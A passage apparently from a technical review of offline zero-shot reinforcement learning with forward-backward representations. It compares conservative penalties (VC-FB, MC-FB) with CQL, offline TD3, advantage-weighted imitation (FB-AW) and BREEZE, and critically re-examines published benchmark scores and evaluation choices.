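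Vanilla FB has no conservative penalty, yet it beat CQL on Walker with both RND and DIAYN data, and on Quadruped with DIAYN data by 323 to 186. So VC-FB's lead over CQL on these domains cannot all be due to its penalty. FB may have a real advantage if learning to predict future states gives the network a richer training signal than the rewards of one task do. CQL may also have been badly tuned for these domains. The experiments do not separate these explanations.

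The scores of offline TD3 show that the DIAYN data contained much more than any FB method extracted.

| Task, DIAYN data | Vanilla FB | VC-FB | CQL | Offline TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadruped, stand | 459 | 430 | 299 | 848 |
| Quadruped, roll | 460 | 415 | 264 | 709 |
| Quadruped, roll fast | 287 | 260 | 164 | 446 |
| Quadruped, jump | 363 | 357 | 196 | 410 |
| Maze, top right | 0 | 0 | 760 | 796 |
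| Maze, bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 799 |

Jeen and colleagues left offline TD3 out of their main comparison because CQL did better in aggregate. Their claim that the penalised methods outperformed all others on DIAYN is true only if offline TD3 is excluded. They also report that vanilla FB achieved 80% of offline TD3's score, which implies an IQM of about 124 for offline TD3, slightly below CQL's 128.

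The ordinary mean gives a different order. Averaging the published scores over all 51 combinations gives 191 for offline TD3, 156 for VC-FB and 152 for CQL. (The paper reports means of 154 for VC-FB and 138 for CQL, but both differences are smaller than offline TD3's lead.) When tasks differ as much as these do, the IQM doesn't show how well a method does on its best tasks, and offline TD3 scores above 700 on several tasks but close to zero on Jaco. Someone who needs one robot to do one task well may care more about those high scores than about the middle of the distribution.

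The choice of checkpoint also raises all of these figures. The training command that Jeen, Bewley and Cullen give in *zero shot rl*, their public code repository, takes the names of the test tasks as an argument so that the program can score the agent on them during training. For each dataset and domain, the reported scores come from the checkpoint that did best on those tasks, out of 50 in a million steps. If a method's IQM fluctuated independently between checkpoints with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 50 would be about 22 points above its average, compared with about 9 points if the standard deviation were 4.

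Neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, so the real effect is probably smaller. Every method benefits from it to some extent, but a method whose performance fluctuates more will benefit more, and one that peaks early and then deteriorates is still scored at its peak. Such differences between methods could produce MC-FB's 8-point lead over CQL, but VC-FB's 49-point lead over vanilla FB is much harder to explain this way.

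## When do the penalties fail or make things worse?

On high-quality datasets, VC-FB performs worse than vanilla FB. This contradicts the claim by Jeen and colleagues that their methods perform no worse on such datasets, though their task scores support the claim fairly well for MC-FB. The conservative budget should prevent such losses by switching both penalties off when there is little overestimation to correct. If this worked perfectly, a penalised model would match vanilla FB wherever it could not improve on it.

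### Large and varied datasets

Jeen and colleagues trained the FB variants on RND datasets ranging from 100,000 to 10 million transitions. On the small datasets, VC-FB scored 2.5 times as high as vanilla FB. The gap narrowed as the dataset grew, and on the full dataset the two scored 390 and 389. This would be expected if the penalty corrects value estimates for actions missing from the data. The comparison covers only RND, where the penalties had helped most.

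They also trained all three variants on the full DIAYN and RANDOM datasets. The table below shows their published IQMs next to the ordinary means of the 17 task scores in their appendix.

| Full dataset | Vanilla FB, IQM | VC-FB, IQM | MC-FB, IQM | Vanilla FB, mean | VC-FB, mean | MC-FB, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND | 389 | 390 | 396 | 404 | 401 | 410 |
| DIAYN | 269 | 280 | 283 | 285 | 212 | 298 |
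| RANDOM | 111 | 131 | 133 | 117 | 99 | 107 |
| All | 256 | 267 | 271 | 269 | 237 | 272 |

Both penalties score slightly higher than vanilla FB on every dataset by the published IQMs, but VC-FB's mean score is 12% lower than vanilla FB's overall and 25% lower on DIAYN. The choice of statistic does not explain the conflict, because the IQM of the 17 DIAYN task scores is 225 for vanilla FB and 140 for VC-FB. Pooling individual runs instead of task scores would change these figures somewhat, but probably not enough to put VC-FB ahead. The two tables may not describe the same runs, since the aggregate scores use three seeds and the task scores use five, according to the captions.

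VC-FB's deficit comes entirely from Quadruped, where it scored 2,037 fewer points than vanilla FB in total and did worse on 14 of the 15 dataset-task combinations. The gaps are largest on the DIAYN dataset. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Quadruped task, full DIAYN data | Vanilla FB | MC-FB | VC-FB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 763 (725–814) | 804 (756–851) | 432 (176–688) |
| Roll | 767 (726–808) | 761 (736–786) | 350 (152–650) |
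| Roll fast | 497 (480–514) | 495 (491–498) | 293 (179–407) |
| Jump | 628 (587–669) | 608 (594–622) | 234 (89–379) |
| Escape | 65 (62–69) | 67 (55–79) | 21 (14–27) |

VC-FB's intervals lie entirely below those of vanilla FB on all five tasks. On the 100,000-transition sample, vanilla FB averaged 323 and VC-FB 299. On the far larger full dataset, vanilla FB's average rose to 544, while VC-FB's fell to 266. VC-FB's intervals are also very wide, which suggests that some runs trained reasonably well and others collapsed.

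Outside Quadruped, VC-FB scored 433 points more than vanilla FB in total. On the full RND data, it scored 425 in the top-right room of the maze, where vanilla FB scored 0. The risk of using VC-FB on a large dataset therefore depends on the robot, which the aggregate scores don't show.

### Results from a second research group

*Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* offers a partial replication. The paper proposes a competing method, BREEZE, and trains vanilla FB, VC-FB and MC-FB as baselines on Walker, Jaco and Quadruped. For each domain, it uses four exploratory datasets (RND, APS, PROTO and DIAYN), both in full and in samples of 100,000 transitions.

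| | Vanilla FB | VC-FB | MC-FB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full data: average score | 366 | 341 | 368 |
| Full data: pairs above / equal to / below vanilla FB | – | 2 / 0 / 10 | 4 / 1 / 7 |
| 100,000 transitions: average score | 193 | 211 | 198 |
| 100,000 transitions: pairs above / equal to / below vanilla FB | – | 9 / 0 / 3 | 7 / 0 / 5 |

On full data, VC-FB averages somewhat below vanilla FB and MC-FB is level with it, the same pattern as in the means of Jeen and colleagues' task scores. Most of the differences are small compared with the variation between seeds. VC-FB's deficit exceeds the sum of the two methods' standard deviations in only one pair, Quadruped with RND data, where it scored 609 against 671. But if the penalty made no difference and the 12 pairs were independent, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2, in either direction, would occur only about 4% of the time. MC-FB has one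 clear gain, 643 against 562 on Quadruped with DIAYN data.

On that last pair, VC-FB scored 511, 9% below vanilla FB, whereas Jeen and colleagues found a loss of about half. The two groups used different sets of Quadruped tasks, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a few failed runs probably contributed to the size of the earlier loss. The interest a paper has in weak baselines when it promotes its own method would not explain why VC-FB does worse than vanilla FB, since both are baselines.

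VC-FB also helped on small samples in the replication, but its average gain was 9%, compared with the 31% by the mean that Jeen and colleagues reported. MC-FB's gain was 2%. Part of the difference comes from the replication leaving out Maze, which accounted for nearly all of MC-FB's original gain on RND data. On Walker with RND data, where both groups tested the same four tasks, the results agree well. VC-FB averaged 394 and vanilla FB 252 in the original, compared with 350 and 264 in the replication. Both groups also found almost no gain on Walker with small DIAYN samples.

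### Why a penalty could hurt when data is plentiful

The penalty compares the model's highest-scoring actions with the action in the recorded transition, without directly checking whether those actions occur elsewhere in the data. A good action that is rare in the data can therefore lose value.

The CQL penalty can push a better action's estimate below a worse one's when the better action is rare in the data, even if the targets are correct. Suppose a state has two actions with true values of 10 and 12, and the worse one makes up 99% of the data for that state. If the tabular CQL update runs until the estimates settle, with μ proportional to exp(Q), α = 0.1 and the targets fixed at the true values, the better action's estimate ends up 0.87 below the worse one's. Any α above about 0.04 reverses the ranking. If both actions were equally common in the data, the ranking would survive for every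 α, but at α = 1 the difference between the estimates would shrink from 2 to about 1, which a neural network could more easily get wrong.

This could matter for DIAYN data, which mixes many skills. An action that suits one task may belong to only one skill among dozens, and so be rare in any given state even though the dataset is large. Jeen and colleagues did not test this explanation. It seems less likely in Quadruped, where a single torque command usually changes little about the robot's future, so the true differences between actions should be small and the gap should stay within the budget.

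Slow changes in α are another possible cause. If the gap is large early in training, α grows and then takes tens of thousands of updates to shrink, and the penalty could meanwhile push F and B into a poor configuration. That might happen with some seeds and not others, which would fit the wide intervals. The published curves show only returns. Plots of α during training would help separate the two explanations. They would also show whether MC-FB avoids the losses because its penalty is harmless on broad data or because it is mostly inactive there.

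The evidence on unsupported actions is better in single-task learning. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) sorted a policy's actions during training into three groups: those within the data, beneficial ones outside it and detrimental ones outside it. On D4RL's medium-expert data, the last two groups were almost equally common, so a penalty that treats them alike would suppress good actions about as often as bad ones. This dataset also produced the largest share of actions outside the data, because its behaviour is so narrow. However, the experiment used a different algorithm, and the proportions may differ considerably for an FB agent with random task vectors.

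A further candidate is the single weight α, which responds to the average gap over all tasks. The tasks differ in how much is at stake. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* proves a result about task vectors drawn uniformly from a sphere of radius 1. For such a vector, the expected variance of returns between policies is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d) / d

where the λs measure how much the achievable behaviours vary along each direction of the feature space. Suppose d = 50 and behaviours vary in only five directions, with a variance of 1 in each. A random task then has an expected variance of 5/50 = 0.1, while a task vector along one of the five directions has a variance of 1. For most random tasks, in other words, it hardly matters which policy the agent follows.

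In VC-FB, half of the task vectors are of this random kind. In these tasks, a gap of a given size is more likely to be an error than in tasks that correspond to real behaviour, where one action may truly be much better than another. The penalty applies the same α to both kinds of task. This follows from the definitions, but nobody has tested it on VC-FB.

The paper's remedy is to compute each task vector from a stretch of a recorded trajectory, by adding up the discounted features of its states and rescaling the sum to length 1. Training policies on these vectors raised zero-shot performance by 20% on average across several methods. The penalty might not benefit too, because DVC-FB, which also takes the penalty's task vectors from the data, did worse than VC-FB. However, each of DVC-FB's vectors represents a single state rather than a stretch of behaviour.

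### Data that lacks the necessary states

The penalties barely helped on the 100,000-transition RANDOM dataset. The ordinary mean score over the 17 tasks was 58 for vanilla FB, 59 for VC-FB and 60 for MC-FB. The random agent that collected the data rarely got far from where it started. A penalty can lower the value of an action in a recorded state, but the agent can't learn from it how to cross a room that is missing from the data.

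Jeen and colleagues conclude that this dataset is not informative enough to yield valuable policies. That is too strong for at least one task. GC-IQL, the goal-reaching method in their comparison, scored 925 on reaching the goal in the maze's starting room, with a confidence interval of 915 to 929. Vanilla FB scored 18 on the same task, VC-FB 26 and MC-FB 10. CQL also averaged 48 on Jaco, where none of these three averaged more than 7. The data did contain some useful information, and neither penalty helped FB to extract it. (Offline TD3 also scored 0 on the maze task, despite having its rewards.)

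They support their conclusion with results from the full RANDOM dataset, where the published IQMs show gains of 18% for VC-FB and 20% for MC-FB. If the penalties help with a larger dataset, the small sample presumably contained too little information for them to be useful. But the task scores for the full dataset show no such gain, since both penalised methods have a lower mean than vanilla FB. The larger dataset did roughly double vanilla FB's mean, from 58 to 117.

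More data helped on the other datasets too. Using the full datasets instead of the small samples raised vanilla FB's overall IQM from 99 to 256, whereas adding VC-FB's penalty to the small samples raised it to 148. Where an agent can safely collect more data, doing so will probably help more than a penalty, but the data needs to be varied. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Dual-Value Forward-Backward Representation*, found that an FB agent that gathers its own data explores poorly, and that the lack of variety damages its successor measures. They add a separate value function that rewards exploration, and report better zero-shot scores than competing methods on all 12 of their tasks.

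*Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* addresses the same problem on four-legged robots. When the agent explored by following random task vectors, the variety of its data stopped growing and performance deteriorated. The paper's method, FB-MEBE, instead estimates how often the agent has already produced each behaviour and selects a behaviour with probability proportional to

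(estimated density + ε)^(−β)

where ε is a small constant and β sets how strongly the agent favours rare behaviours. With β = 1 and a negligible ε, it selects a behaviour with a density of 0.001 a hundred times as often as one with a density of 0.1. In practice the paper estimates the density of states, and the agent sets out to reach rare ones. The resulting policies ran on a real robot without further training.

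Both methods require the agent to act while it learns, so they cannot help someone who has only the logs of an existing controller, which is the situation that motivated the penalties. Collecting data in simulation first, as FB-MEBE does, is a reasonable compromise if a good simulator exists.

### Choosing a budget without rewards

Narrow data also makes it hard to choose how strong the penalty should be. Jeen and colleagues attribute the shortfall against CQL on D4RL to the penalty's weight. Automatic tuning avoids the fragile choice of a fixed weight but still requires choosing a budget. Jeen and colleagues give no rule for deriving their budgets of 50 and 45, or for finding the right value for a new dataset.

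Both penalties were tested with several budgets on Walker and Maze, using RND and RANDOM data. VC-FB was also tested with several budgets on Walker2D, using medium-expert data. On ExORL, each result is the highest return reached at any point in training, averaged over three seeds, so a budget that lets the agent peak early and then collapse can look as good as one that keeps training stable.

The sweeps also rely on test returns, which are unavailable in the setting FB is designed for. A user with reward-free data and no simulator cannot run policies trained under ten budgets and keep the best. The user might know which task the old controller performed, but a budget that suits that task could be wrong for others, and even checking the new policy on that task means running it on the real system.

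Some checks on the budget need no external reward, because each training task vector z defines its own reward, approximately B(s)ᵀz, which can be computed for every recorded state. If the highest such reward in the data is 20, no value should exceed about 20 × 50 = 1,000 at γ = 0.98. Predictions far above this suggest that the budget is too loose. The recorded trajectories also show what the old controller earned on z. Suppose it earned a discounted total of 300 from some set of states, but the penalised model predicts only 120 for π_z, the policy meant to be best for z. Either the prediction is too low or the policy is worse than the old controller, and in both cases the budget may be too strict.

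Such checks could rule out extreme budgets but could not identify the best one, because a model can keep all its values within a plausible range and still rank the actions wrongly. The comparison with the old controller also needs whole trajectories, which are broken up by uniform subsampling like that used for the 100,000-transition datasets. Jeen and colleagues tried neither check. The task vectors proposed in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* would be a natural choice for both, since they correspond to things the robot has done.

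### Fine-tuning the trained models

A penalised model trained on poor data could still be useful as a starting point for later training. Jeen and colleagues had reason to expect this because others had successfully fine-tuned CQL models on new tasks. They tested this on Walker in two ways, but neither worked.

In the offline experiment, models trained on the small RANDOM dataset were trained further on RND data for up to 250,000 steps. They improved, but no faster than models trained from scratch, on both the full RND dataset and the small sample. This is a weak test of fine-tuning in general, because the initial models averaged only about 100 to 110 on Walker and so had learned little that could help with further training. Starting from a model trained on narrow but competent behaviour would be more informative.

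In the online experiment, the agent attempted a specified task and learned from its own experience for up to 500,000 steps. No method consistently improved on its initial performance. Jeen and colleagues first suspected a known problem with CQL. A conservative model underestimates the value of many actions, so when the agent tries a mediocre action, the result is better than predicted and the policy shifts towards that action. They rejected this explanation because FB does not learn from observed rewards. They think it more likely that FB cannot use the narrow data an agent collects while pursuing one task.

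Their reason for rejecting the first explanation is not conclusive. FB learns from observed transitions, and these can also turn out better than predicted. Suppose the policy's usual action is worth 10 but the model estimates 3, and another action is worth 5 but the model estimates 1. If the agent tries the second action and corrects its predicted future states, its estimate rises to 5 and the policy switches to it, at least until the agent corrects the first estimate too. The update uses no observed reward, because the task vector already contains the reward. Measuring the predicted values at the start of fine-tuning would show whether they were too low.

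Later work suggests that the failure is not inherent in FB. Sun and colleagues improved on zero-shot performance by fine-tuning their agents with a scheme that keeps two value functions, and their method led on 10 of 12 tasks. But their agents had also gathered varied data by exploring, so the success could come as much from better pre-training as from the fine-tuning scheme. Zheng and colleagues describe fine-tuning the zero-shot policy with an ordinary RL algorithm, which learns directly from the task's rewards instead of continuing FB training. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) adapts at test time by searching for a better policy within the family the model has already learned. None of this work fine-tunes VC-FB or MC-FB, so it remains unclear whether the penalties make later training harder.

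### What does "safe" mean here?

The experiments on VC-FB and MC-FB measure only return, so they don't show whether these conservative methods are safe. Safety matters because part of the case for learning offline is that exploring with a real machine can be dangerous. A walking score of 446 out of 1,000 could come from a robot that walks slowly for the whole episode or from one that walks well for half of it and then falls, and an operator would see these as very different outcomes.

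Research on constrained reinforcement learning treats safety as a separate quantity. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) describes the standard formulation, in which each step has a cost C as well as a reward R, and the discounted total cost should stay within an allowance b:

maximise over π, minimise over λ ≥ 0: E[ Σ γᵗR ] − λ ( E[ Σ γᵗC ] − b )

If the policy incurs more cost than b, the multiplier λ grows, and the policy then has to give up reward to reduce the cost. VC-FB's penalty looks similar, with α in place of λ and the conservative budget τ in place of b. The difference is in what they limit. Here b limits events in the environment, such as collisions, while τ limits a gap between two of the model's own predictions. A model can satisfy τ exactly while its policy drives the robot into a wall. (The constrained method has a guarantee only in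 the limit of infinite data, so it would not solve the problem of small datasets either.)

The actor can also choose an unsupported action despite its lowered value, because it picks whichever action has the highest Fᵀz, and the recorded actions may be poor for the task. VC-FB tolerates gaps within the budget. It also computes its penalty only in recorded states, so it does not directly lower the values of actions in states unlike any in the data. If a reckless controller collected the data, the recorded actions may themselves be dangerous, and the penalty then raises their values.

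FB can represent a cost at test time with a task vector z_c, and F(s, a, z)ᵀz_c then predicts the discounted cost of taking action a and then following π_z. VC-FB could make this prediction misleadingly low for unsupported actions. In the idealised case with a fixed B, the penalty moves F against z for actions that the model favours too strongly. If costs arise in the same states as rewards, as when running fast also uses a lot of energy, z and z_c point in similar directions, so lowering the predicted reward also lowers the predicted cost. Nobody has measured the size of this effect in a trained model.

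No published study of FB appears to count constraint violations or measure how far the chosen actions are from the recorded ones. The closest is the FB-MEBE paper, which measures foot dragging. Policies from ordinary FB dragged the robot's feet too much to be used on the real machine. Adding a second critic that rewards natural movement reduced the dragging, but the robot also explored less and performed worse. The researchers suspect this is because the critic favours standing still. FB-MEBE keeps the critic and makes up for the lost exploration by seeking out rare behaviours.

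Single-task studies offer a possible way to measure how far a policy's actions are from the data. *Mildly Conservative Regularized Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) collected 51,200 actions from each of three trained policies and compared them with the same number of recorded actions using t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional points in two dimensions. On HalfCheetah's medium-replay dataset, all three policies' actions matched the recorded ones well. On the random dataset, BCQ and TD3+BC, two methods meant to keep a policy close to the data, produced mostly actions outside the dataset. VC-FB does not constrain its policy at all, so it may also stray from the data.

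Such maps have limits, because t-SNE distorts distances and comparing actions without their states can miss unsupported ones. A torque that is common in the data while the robot stands may never occur there while it runs. A better test for VC-FB would find the recorded states most similar to the robot's current one, measure how far the chosen action is from the actions taken in those states, and report that distance alongside the return and the number of falls.

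## Does keeping the policy close to the data work better?

VC-FB and MC-FB lower the predictions for unsupported actions but leave the policy free to choose any action. The main alternative trains the policy to imitate recorded actions, so that it rarely chooses anything else. On data from agents pursuing particular tasks, imitation has worked far better than vanilla FB. It probably works better than the penalties too, but only one paper compares the two approaches directly, and the imitation method in that paper also uses different networks. On exploratory data, imitation can make the policy worse.

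In the three-state environment, a policy trained only on recorded actions has no examples of the overrated action a₂ to copy, so it avoids a₂ even if the estimate stays at 80. If the targets use this policy's actions, they exclude a₂ too.

### Advantage weighting

Plain imitation would produce the same behaviour for every task. Advantage weighting makes the imitation depend on the task, by giving more weight to recorded actions that the model rates above the policy's average. Cetin and colleagues adapted the idea from single-task learning and call the result FB-AW. The advantage of a recorded action a for the task vector z is

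A(s, a, z) = F(s, a, z)ᵀz − E[ F(s, a′, z)ᵀz ], with a′ drawn from the policy π_z

For a batch of n transitions, each with its own task vector, the actor maximises

Σ wᵢ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ, zᵢ), where wᵢ = exp(Aᵢ/β) / Σⱼ exp(Aⱼ/β)

Raising log π makes the policy more likely to repeat the recorded action. The temperature β sets how selective this imitation is. A very large β gives plain imitation, while a very small one puts nearly all the weight on a few transitions. The weights also depend on z, so a recorded step backwards gets a high weight if z encodes walking backwards and a low one if it encodes walking forwards.

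The vanilla actor follows the gradient of Fᵀz, which can lead it to actions outside the data. FB-AW's actor uses Fᵀz only to weight recorded actions. These weights depend partly on the average Fᵀz of the policy's own actions, which may be unsupported. But for a given state and task, this average is the same for every recorded action, so an error in it changes how much the state counts in the batch but not which recorded actions get more weight.

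Cetin and colleagues also corrected a bias in the weights. The exponential of each advantage appears in its own denominator, so an unusually good action partly cancels its own weight. Their fix, which comes from a statistics paper of 2003, divides each weight by the sum of the others and rescales the results to add up to 1:

w′ᵢ ∝ wᵢ / (1 − wᵢ)

With β = 1 and advantages of 0, 1 and 2, the ordinary weights are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, and the improved weights are 0.04, 0.13 and 0.82. The bias shrinks with 1/n² under the improved weights, instead of 1/n. In a large batch where no transition dominates, the two sets of weights are nearly the same. The improved weights raised the normalised score, averaged over eight groups of tasks, from 0.91 to 0.96. Nearly half of that gain came from Cheetah's new tasks, where one score varied by hundreds of points between seeds.

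Imitation can still produce unsupported actions. FB-AW's policy is a Gaussian, a single bell curve over actions. If the data for a state contains the actions −1 and 1 equally often, and both are equally good, the best-fitting Gaussian is centred on 0, an action that is not in the data. At test time, FB-AW therefore samples several actions from the policy and takes the one with the highest Fᵀz. This filters out bad actions near 0 only if F is accurate for them. The bootstrapped targets also use a sampled policy action, so FB-AW's training is not fully in-sample.

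### FB-AW helped on purposeful data and hurt on most exploratory data

Cetin and colleagues trained on two kinds of data. One came from RND exploration, and the other, called MOOD, pools everything TD3 agents did while learning a few standard tasks on each robot. The test included these tasks and 15 new ones, such as a headstand for Cheetah. The table gives average scores over five seeds.

| Robot and tasks | MOOD, vanilla FB | MOOD, FB-AW | RND, vanilla FB | RND, FB-AW |
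|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, standard | 618 | 749 | 489 | 424 |
| Cheetah, new | 541 | 661 | 638 | 572 |
| Quadruped, standard | 433 | 809 | 564 | 539 |
| Quadruped, new | 268 | 539 | 424 | 356 |
| Walker, standard | 607 | 849 | 682 | 542 |
| Walker, new | 397 | 609 | 422 | 331 |
| Humanoid, standard | 6.5 | 597 | – | – |
| Humanoid, new | 58 | 436 | – | – |

FB-AW scored higher than vanilla FB in every row on MOOD and lower in every row on RND. The difference was largest on Humanoid, a simulated human body, where vanilla FB learned almost nothing. Humanoid has no RND scores because RND exploration is insufficient there even for single-task training. Vanilla FB mostly did worse on MOOD than on RND, although MOOD contains skilled behaviour. Unsupported actions would explain this, since skilled agents try fewer kinds of action.

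Advantage weighting also hurts methods other than FB on RND data. It lowered the average score of successor features with Laplacian eigenfunctions by about 30% on the same RND tasks, compared with 14% for FB. Cetin and colleagues note that conservative methods also hurt single-task agents on RND data. A plausible reason is that an agent exploring for novelty rarely takes a good action for any particular task. Its data may still be varied enough to make F accurate, and a policy that isn't held close to the data can then find better actions than any in the dataset.

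The Jaco arm is an exception. On reaching tasks with RND data, FB-AW averaged 72 and vanilla FB averaged 33 at the best of three sizes of d. FB-AW also led at the other two sizes. So knowing that a dataset is exploratory is not enough to choose between the two methods. Cetin and colleagues suggest training several variants and checking each on a few validation tasks. That requires running the policies, which someone with only recorded data may be unable to do.

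They also compared the rewards that trained models predicted along a trajectory with the rewards the agent received. On MOOD data, vanilla FB overestimated the rewards, and advantage weighting removed the overestimation. The predictions were sums of B(s)ᵀz over the visited states, so the comparison tests the reward encoded by B rather than the values of unsupported actions.

### D4RL scores from different papers

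On nine D4RL locomotion datasets, FB-AW scored 696 in total. Earlier publications reported single-task scores of 693 for IQL, 699 for CQL and 753 for XQL. Copying the recorded actions scored 467. Vanilla FB's scores add up to about 201, although the table lists their total as 22.3, which is roughly their mean. FB-AW therefore did about as well as IQL and CQL without seeing the rewards during training, although its settings were tuned for each environment, as those of the single-task methods were.

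FB-AW beat copying on all nine datasets, but only narrowly on Hopper's medium-expert data, where FB-AW scored 56, copying 53 and IQL 92. In a simulated kitchen where a robot arm must complete several steps in sequence, FB-AW scored 47 and 49 on two datasets, close to IQL's 46 and 51 and far above vanilla FB's 4 and 5.

Nobody appears to have tested FB-AW and VC-FB in the same experiment. Both have published scores on six of the same D4RL datasets, but the baseline scores show how much the implementations differ. The scores here are unweighted averages over those six datasets.

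| Source of the scores | Vanilla FB | Corrected FB | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeen and colleagues | 6 | 40 (VC-FB) | 51 |
| Cetin and colleagues | 30 | 82 (FB-AW) | 73 |

Jeen and colleagues report a score of 3 for vanilla FB on HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, while Cetin and colleagues report 92. Comparing VC-FB's 40 directly with FB-AW's 82 therefore exaggerates the benefit of imitation. VC-FB scored 21% below CQL in its own paper, and FB-AW scored 12% above CQL in its own. This still favours FB-AW, but the two papers also used different implementations of CQL.

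### BREEZE and expectile regression

The direct comparison with VC-FB comes from *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, whose method BREEZE combines imitation with a new way of estimating values. It learns a state value V(s, z), which should equal the value of the best recorded action in s for the task z. In continuous environments, the dataset rarely contains two actions from exactly the same state, so BREEZE cannot simply list the recorded actions and take the maximum. It fits V by expectile regression, a lopsided version of least squares taken from IQL:

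minimise E[ |τ − 1(u < 0)| u² ], where u = F(s, a, z)ᵀz − V(s, z)

The indicator 1(u < 0) equals 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. Recorded actions worth more than V therefore count with weight τ, and those worth less with weight 1 − τ. Setting the derivative to zero gives

τ E[ max(u, 0) ] = (1 − τ) E[ max(−u, 0) ]

At τ = 0.5, V is the average value of the recorded actions. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best recorded action, which is 12 in the earlier example of a state with two recorded actions worth 10 and 12.

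| Share of the better action in the data | V at τ = 0.5 | V at τ = 0.7 | V at τ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.00 | 11.40 | 11.98 |
| 1% | 10.02 | 10.05 | 11.00 |

When the better action made up 1% of the data and the penalty weight was 0.1, the CQL penalty ranked that action below the other. Expectile regression doesn't change either action's estimate. If the better action is rare, V is too low, but the better action still ranks higher. BREEZE sets the expectile τ to 0.99 on ExORL and 0.7 in the kitchen environment. On Quadruped with RND data, performance rose almost steadily with τ.

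V then replaces F(s′, π_z(s′), z)ᵀz in the target of the auxiliary loss on Fᵀz, which removes the policy's action from that loss. The main FB loss still relies on policy actions, because it requires a prediction for every future state and V is a single number. In five of BREEZE's twelve small-data configurations, every next action comes from the policy. In the other seven, a fifth come from the dataset, and each of the rest is the best of two to eight policy samples. The auxiliary loss has a weight of only 0.001 or 0.0001. It could still matter, since the two losses may differ in scale, but BREEZE's protection of the successor measure depends heavily on its policy staying near the data.

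### The closed-form policy

BREEZE's policy should have a high advantage without straying far from the policy that collected the data, here written μ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π‖μ) measures the distance between them. With a price of 1/α per unit of divergence, the problem for one state is

maximise Σ π(a) A(a) − (1/α) KL(π‖μ), subject to Σ π(a) = 1

where A is now F(s, a, z)ᵀz − V(s, z). This α is unrelated to the weight of the conservative penalty, and corresponds to 1/β in FB-AW. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero, with a multiplier λ for the constraint, gives

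A(a) − (1/α)( log π(a) − log μ(a) + 1 ) − λ = 0

and therefore

π(a | s, z) ∝ μ(a | s) exp( α A(s, a, z) )

The policy gives zero probability to any action with μ = 0, however high its estimated value. Among supported actions, a higher estimated value raises an action's probability. At BREEZE's usual α of 0.05, 20 more units of value multiply an action's odds by about 2.7.

Imitation with weights exp(αA) leads to this distribution if the policy can represent it. A Gaussian often can't, as in the case of recorded actions at −1 and 1, so BREEZE uses a diffusion model, which produces an action by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. Training adds noise ε to a recorded action a and asks a network to predict that noise:

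minimise E[ exp( α A(s, a, z) ) ‖ε − predicted noise‖² ]

A diffusion model can learn separate peaks at −1 and 1 and leave the range between them empty. BREEZE removes the noise in 5 or 10 steps. On ExORL, it draws 64 candidate actions at test time, or 32 if it was trained on a small dataset, and takes the one with the highest Fᵀz.

### Why did BREEZE beat VC-FB?

With 100,000 transitions, BREEZE averaged 311 over the twelve dataset-robot pairs, compared with 211 for VC-FB and 193 for vanilla FB. On Walker with RND data, BREEZE scored 525, VC-FB 350 and vanilla FB 264. The next table compares BREEZE with the best of vanilla FB, VC-FB and MC-FB in each case.

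| Dataset | Walker, BREEZE | Walker, best other | Jaco, BREEZE | Jaco, best other | Quadruped, BREEZE | Quadruped, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND | 525 | 350 | 36 | 13 | 474 | 233 |
| APS | 539 | 416 | 38 | 29 | 556 | 351 |
| PROTO | 553 | 513 | 29 | 18 | 181 | 240 |
| DIAYN | 330 | 210 | 22 | 20 | 446 | 295 |

BREEZE lost only on Quadruped with PROTO data, where MC-FB scored 240 and vanilla FB scored 198. Most of the deficit comes from the standing task, where BREEZE scored 59. Standing was its best Quadruped task on the other three datasets, with scores from 651 to 810, so the 59 may reflect failed training or even a misprint.

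The comparison is uneven because the researchers chose BREEZE's settings separately for each dataset and robot but left the other methods at their defaults, apart from the batch size. They also report each method at its best checkpoint, as Jeen and colleagues did. VC-FB's fixed budget may suit some of these datasets poorly, and a better budget would narrow the gap.

BREEZE changes more than the policy. It also replaces the plain networks for F and B with larger ones based on attention, the mechanism used in language models. Enlarging the plain networks did not help vanilla FB. The researchers removed the new networks and the diffusion policy in turn, on the full RND and APS datasets. The results are simple averages of the six published scores.

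| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Vanilla FB | 429 |
| BREEZE with a Gaussian policy | 417 |
| BREEZE with the original F and B networks | 460 |
| BREEZE | 495 |

With a Gaussian policy, BREEZE did no better on average than vanilla FB on these large exploratory datasets, even though it kept the in-sample value function, the weighted imitation and the new networks. Similarly, FB-AW, which also has a Gaussian policy, did worse than vanilla FB on most RND tasks. The diffusion policy seems to make imitation effective on such data, possibly because exploratory data contains many different actions for similar states. However, the Gaussian version also omits BREEZE's normalisation of the data, and it did better than full BREEZE on Walker with RND (707 against 693).

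No ablation covers the small datasets, where BREEZE's lead is largest, and no version keeps the new networks and diffusion model while removing the weighting and the in-sample values. The 311 against 211 result is good evidence for BREEZE as a whole, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from staying near the data. On the full datasets, vanilla FB averaged 366 and BREEZE 442. HILP, a successor-feature method whose features reflect the travel time between states, averaged 413, so using a different representation gave a gain over vanilla FB more than half as large as BREEZE's.

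Training BREEZE for a million steps takes about 20 hours on an A6000 GPU, and up to 39 hours in the configurations that compare many candidate actions. VC-FB takes 12 hours and vanilla FB takes 4. But BREEZE learns faster per step. After 200,000 steps, which take 4 to 8 hours, it reached an aggregate score of 398 on the full datasets, higher than either vanilla FB or VC-FB reached after a million.

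### Corrections for expert-like data

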